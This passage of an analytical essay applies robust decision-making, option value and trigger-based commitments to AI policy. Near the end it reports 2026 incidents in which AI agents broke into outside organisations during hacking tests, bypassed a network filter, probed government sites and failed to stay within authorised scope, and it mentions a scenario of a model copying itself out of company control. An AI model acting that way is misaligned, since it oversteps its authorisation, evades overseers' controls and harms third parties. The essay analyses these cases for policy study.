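However, a fixed standard has to measure what society cares about. Accelerate meets the requirement of 90 in expected wealth everywhere in the range, since it yields 108 even when each hazard has a 20% chance. A society worried about ruin would do better to limit the chance of ruin itself. If it requires at most a 10% chance of ending up with less than 50, Precaution meets the requirement in 50% of the range, while Wait and Accelerate each meet it in 12.5%.

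The doubt Mogensen and Thorstad consider most serious is that approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite without being the best method available. Other voting systems use no threshold of acceptability, and Mogensen and Thorstad leave open whether one of them might be a better model for choosing policies.

### Trials in AI policy

The fullest application to AI policy is Sytsma's (2025) RAND report on economics, *Managing AI's Economic Future*. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. His model distinguishes horizontal automation, which replaces human workers in new tasks, from vertical automation, which improves tasks that machines already do. The scenarios differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. He judged the packages by income growth,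 inequality growth, regret and robustness.

Every one of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the government's goal, which makes this finding more persuasive than a high score on a single standard would be. Other results depended on the goal. Many packages could deliver moderate growth, but fewer combinations of policy and technology could reach higher targets. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across scenarios, so the question of what justifies the weights applies to his scores too. None of his measures covers the risk of catastrophe.

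Work on applying these methods to catastrophic risks so far consists mainly of proposals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about what anyone should do when prevention fails. He recommends stress-testing plans against many futures, as RDM does. His scenarios include a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, and a cyberattack that undermines safety at a biological laboratory.

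To organise this, he proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response and what they would do. The authority could check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. The proposal takes its focus on failure from RDM, but Mengesha does not simulate any policies, and the authority could more easily learn from a registry whether the plans fit together than whether they would work.

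*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies similar thinking to how governments should prepare for emergencies. A broad set of AI scenarios would identify many more useful capabilities than any government could afford. The paper suggests choosing capabilities that are valuable in many futures and ones that give low-cost protection against the most severe futures, and it names RDM as a suitable method. These criteria can conflict, because a capability that helps only in the worst future will score badly on the first. A government with a limited budget still has to decide how much weight to give the second. The paper also asks for a "representative" set of scenarios, which raises the counting problem again, because someone has to decide what share of the set each kind of future should have.

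*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for choosing between options such as releasing an AI system, delaying it or adding safeguards. The methods include RDM, cost-benefit analysis and decision trees. The paper concludes that the suitability of such techniques for the most advanced AI "remains largely untested and highly context-dependent", and lists the choice of method as an open problem for developers and researchers.

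RDM is difficult to apply to these risks partly because it needs a model. The Bureau of Reclamation could simulate a reservoir because engineers understand how water moves through it, and Sytsma could adapt economic theory about growth. There is no accepted model of how people might lose control of an AI system, or of how much a given safeguard would help. Analysts could still test policies against several rival models, and this might show which disagreements matter most. But passing every test would show only that a policy was robust to the failures the modellers had thought to include.

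## Waiting, learning and irreversible choices

The earlier rules assume that a government chooses once, but a government that rejects a precaution this year can often adopt it next year, when scientists may know more about the hazard. An analysis that ignores this can lead a government to spend money on precautions too early. It can also lead a government to commit too early to a dangerous technology, which may be as hard to undo as the spending.

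### What it costs to wait

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hazard is real. A precaution that never fails costs 2 whether it is taken now or later. Without it, a real hazard causes a loss of 80. Scientists will eventually find out whether the hazard is real, but if it is, there is a probability *h* that the harm occurs before they find out.

Acting now costs 2 in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard turns out not to be real. If it is real, the society either loses 80 because the harm came first, or pays 2 for the precaution in time. The average cost of waiting is

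0.1 × [80*h* + 2(1 − *h*)] = 0.2 + 7.8*h*

Waiting costs more on average than acting now, which costs 2, only if *h* is above about 23%. If *h* is 10%, waiting costs 0.98 on average, less than half as much as acting now. An official who thought they could choose only once would have bought the precaution, because 10% is four times the break-even probability of 2.5%.

| Chance that a real hazard strikes before anyone knows | Act now if the chance that the hazard is real is above |
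|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 23% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 0% | 100% |

The top row shows the once-only choice, and it also applies when the disaster itself would be the first proof of danger. People who agree on a hazard's probability may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about *h*, which may be as hard to estimate as that probability.

Maximin and minimax regret don't take *h* into account, so applying them doesn't require an estimate of it. Both rules would recommend immediately adopting a precaution this cheap and certain to work, even if the chance of the harm striking first were one in a million.

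### Option value

Economists have studied irreversible choices of this kind since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, wrote about projects such as developing a wilderness. Development destroys the wilderness permanently, while leaving the land alone keeps the option to develop it later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

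The OECD calls this quasi-option value, though many writers just call it option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not on risk aversion. In the example, if *h* is 10%, being able to wait saves a risk-neutral society 1.02, the difference between 2 and 0.98.

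Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. A government that faces irreversible harm and expects to learn more about it should be willing to pay a premium now to keep its options open, much as an investor pays for the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later. Unlike the Catastrophic Harm Principle, which depends on the size of the loss, this principle can apply to a fairly modest loss if it is permanent. Sunstein accepts that every choice is irreversible in some sense, since time runs one way, so officials still have to judge which losses are serious enough to count.

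### Irreversible precautions

The principle can count against precaution as well as for it, because precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment is often impossible to recover, and mentions fishing fleets as the usual example. Waiting looks attractive in the example above because a society that buys the precaution cannot get its 2 back if the hazard turns out not to be real.

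The threshold for *h* changes a great deal if the society can undo one side of the choice. For example, it might be able to recover 1.5 of the price on learning that there was no hazard, or, if the harm struck first, to repair 60 of the 80 in damage after paying the usual 2.

| What the society can undo | Act now if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| Most of the cost of the precaution | 6% |
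| Most of the harm | 90% |
| Both | 22.5% |

Sunk costs favour delay while lasting harm favours acting early, so the threshold hardly moves when both become easier to undo. An argument for precaution or delay therefore has to consider both whether the harm is irreversible and whether the regulation is hard to repeal. The table gives a reason to prefer precautions that a government can cancel cheaply, such as a temporary licensing rule instead of a permanent ban.

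### When learning calls for more restraint now

Many hazards build up gradually, so the choice is how much of something to use today, not whether to buy a single safeguard. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed that expecting better science is a reason to use less in the meantime only under quite restrictive conditions.

Gollier and colleagues model a society that consumes something useful, such as fossil fuel, in two periods. Part of what it uses in the first period remains harmful in the second. The damage is proportional to the accumulated amount, but nobody knows how severe it will be. They compare two societies with the same beliefs today, one of which expects to learn more from research before the second period, and ask which should consume less now.

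The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much a society saves today. The society will be able to fit its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to save. But its later consumption will also be more variable, because it will depend on what researchers find, and a prudent society saves more in response.

The first effect grows with risk aversion and the second with prudence. For the family of utility functions used earlier, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption *c*, the standard measures are

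absolute risk aversion = γ/*c*

absolute prudence = (γ + 1)/*c*

Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies more restraint now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Here that means γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the prospect of learning doesn't change how much to consume today. With a γ of 2, the value used in many of the earlier calculations, it is a reason to consume more today.

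They then added irreversibility by assuming that the society cannot remove the harmful stock faster than it decays naturally. In their example, 90% of early consumption stays harmful, and the damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal probability. Research can at best move those odds from 50–50 to 70–30. With a γ of 0.5, the best research cuts ideal early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the stock is irreversible. With logarithmic utility, research changes early consumption only once it is informative enough for irreversibility to matter. With a γ of 2, the two considerations have opposite effects on early consumption, so better information sometimes lowers it and sometimes raises it.

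Gollier and colleagues point out that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle which case applies. Many climate models used logarithmic utility and had no irreversibility constraint, a combination in which learning has no effect. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this explains why Nordhaus and others had found that learning hardly affects climate policy.

Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents more favourable results, suggesting that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time. In the standard utility function, that unwillingness corresponds to a high γ, so the two positions are closer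 than they seem.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Adopting a new technology may be the irreversible step. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back.

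Each year without a disaster lowers the society's estimate of the chance that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. After 20 quiet years the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. Adoption therefore starts slowly, in the sectors where harm would be smallest, and speeds up later.

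In their numerical example, half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one instead improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because damage is assumed to grow with the technology's power, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

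These long delays arise partly because the two technologies begin equally productive, so at first nobody would gain by switching even if there were no danger. With growth of 2.6%, no sector adopts for about 18 years under the formula. The delays would be much less dramatic, though still long, if the new technology were 50% more productive from the start. About 12% of sectors should then adopt at once and the rest within 30 years.

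Private firms would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct their incentives if the regulator can set it separately for each sector. If it can't, Acemoglu and Lensman recommend keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more years have passed without a disaster.

### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, regardless of how much anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, so slowing adoption delays the evidence as well as the harm.

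Take a technology that brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10. In a single period, adoption breaks even at a 10% chance that it is harmful. If the society weights both periods equally and can abandon the technology after the first, it should adopt fully at any chance up to about 18%. A bad first period is worth risking to find out whether the second will be good. (The January 2024 draft has a sign error in this threshold, which the figure here corrects.)

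More caution is warranted again when adoption is irreversible. If the society in the same example can never reduce its use, it should adopt fully only when the chance of harm is below about 5%. At 10%, it should adopt halfway, which gives it an even chance of discovering the harm if it is real and limits the level of use it would be stuck with.

This reasoning suits harms that appear early and on a small scale, such as misinformation or lost jobs. It is much less reassuring for a technology that might cause no harm until it causes a catastrophe, because wider use would then increase the potential damage without producing a useful warning.

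Regulators can sometimes learn about a technology's risks without allowing its full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm and testing it in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. After a trial, the regulator releases or withdraws the algorithm. They find that this achieves the best outcome for society even though developers and regulators disagree about the risks, whereas a tax on expected harm does not, because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

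*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, given what it knows so far, and forbids the company developing it to go faster. The regulator updates this limit as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. If a company with these incentives still goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for everyone.

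Within their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee over everything the company might know or want. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters because a company that expects the rules to soften can act in ways that help soften them. But the guarantee doesn't cover the regulator's own ignorance, because someone must still supply a probability that the technology is dangerous.

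### Plans with triggers

Planners can prepare for later choices instead of just postponing them. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) presents a method for this and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, planners estimate the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals, such as a certain rise in sea level. They then draw a diagram, like a metro map, showing which measures could take over at that point and which earlier choices would rule some of them out.

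The government uses the map to choose a few actions to take now, some of them only to keep later routes open. It also chooses what to monitor and which readings should trigger the next step. It doesn't have to predict when the sea will reach a given level, as long as it notices in time that the sea is approaching that level.

Spending on monitoring can be better than either acting now or simply waiting. In the example, if *h* is 30%, waiting costs 2.54 and acting now costs 2. If spending 0.3 on monitoring reduced *h* to 10%, waiting would cost 0.98, for a total of 1.28. Monitoring loses this advantage if it doesn't make the news arrive earlier, or if the precaution takes too long to put in place once the news arrives.

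A trigger also has to be set somewhere. Take one alarm that misses 10% of real hazards and goes off falsely in 20% of harmless cases, and a jumpier one that misses only 1% but goes off falsely in half of them. If the society buys the precaution whenever the alarm sounds, and the harm never strikes first, the average costs are:

Calmer alarm: 0.1 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 80) + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.34

Jumpier alarm: 0.1 × (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 80) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.18

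The more sensitive alarm is better, even though most of its warnings are false. A government using it would look foolish fairly often and might be tempted to switch it off.

AI companies have adopted their own triggers, often called if-then commitments. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises in advance to add safeguards, or to stop, if it finds them. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on this policy, because those who expect the company to find no such abilities don't expect it to have to do either.

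### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

The worry about exposure is that *h* is high. To include the worry about entrenchment in the example, suppose that a precaution designed today has only a 75% chance of being the right one, and that the society could still buy the right one if it learned the truth in time. The threshold for acting now then rises from an *h* of 23% to about 32%. A company choosing when to adopt AI has a similar problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that rapid progress makes AI more valuable without necessarily making today's irreversible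 systems more valuable, and favours small trials when what a firm learns from them will outlast the current models.

Delay may also raise the price of the precaution, as companies and customers come to depend on the technology. In the example, only a large increase would make waiting the worse choice, because a society that waits pays only if the hazard proves real. With an *h* of 10%, waiting remains better until the later price exceeds about 13, more than six times the present price.

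### Do companies stop when the alarm sounds?

These calculations assume that the society buys the precaution once it learns the hazard is real. If it might not, waiting is worth less. With an *h* of 10% and a probability *q* of following through, the average cost of waiting is 8 − 7.02*q*, which is below the cost of 2 for buying now only if *q* is above about 85%. A government that expects to act on a clear warning 80% of the time should therefore buy the precaution now.

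Events in 2026 give some evidence about *q* for AI companies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the terms of the example, Anthropic decided that taking the precaution when it was needed would put it at too great a disadvantage, because a rival could carry on.

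Even so, several pauses followed within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

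OpenAI went further in September, when it paused the remaining training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

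So the companies do sometimes stop, and it would be wrong to put *q* near zero. But most of these pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. They show that companies will accept a short delay after an embarrassing incident, which is weak evidence that one would give up its lead because of a test result.

The closest example of a trigger working as intended came at the end of September, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI had placed its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing that model with its hacking abilities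 restricted. Whether this counts as following through depends on how well the restrictions work, since the trigger required safeguards but not necessarily a halt.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a company would keep a commitment to stop when stopping is expensive, and it would help if the commitment also bound its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.
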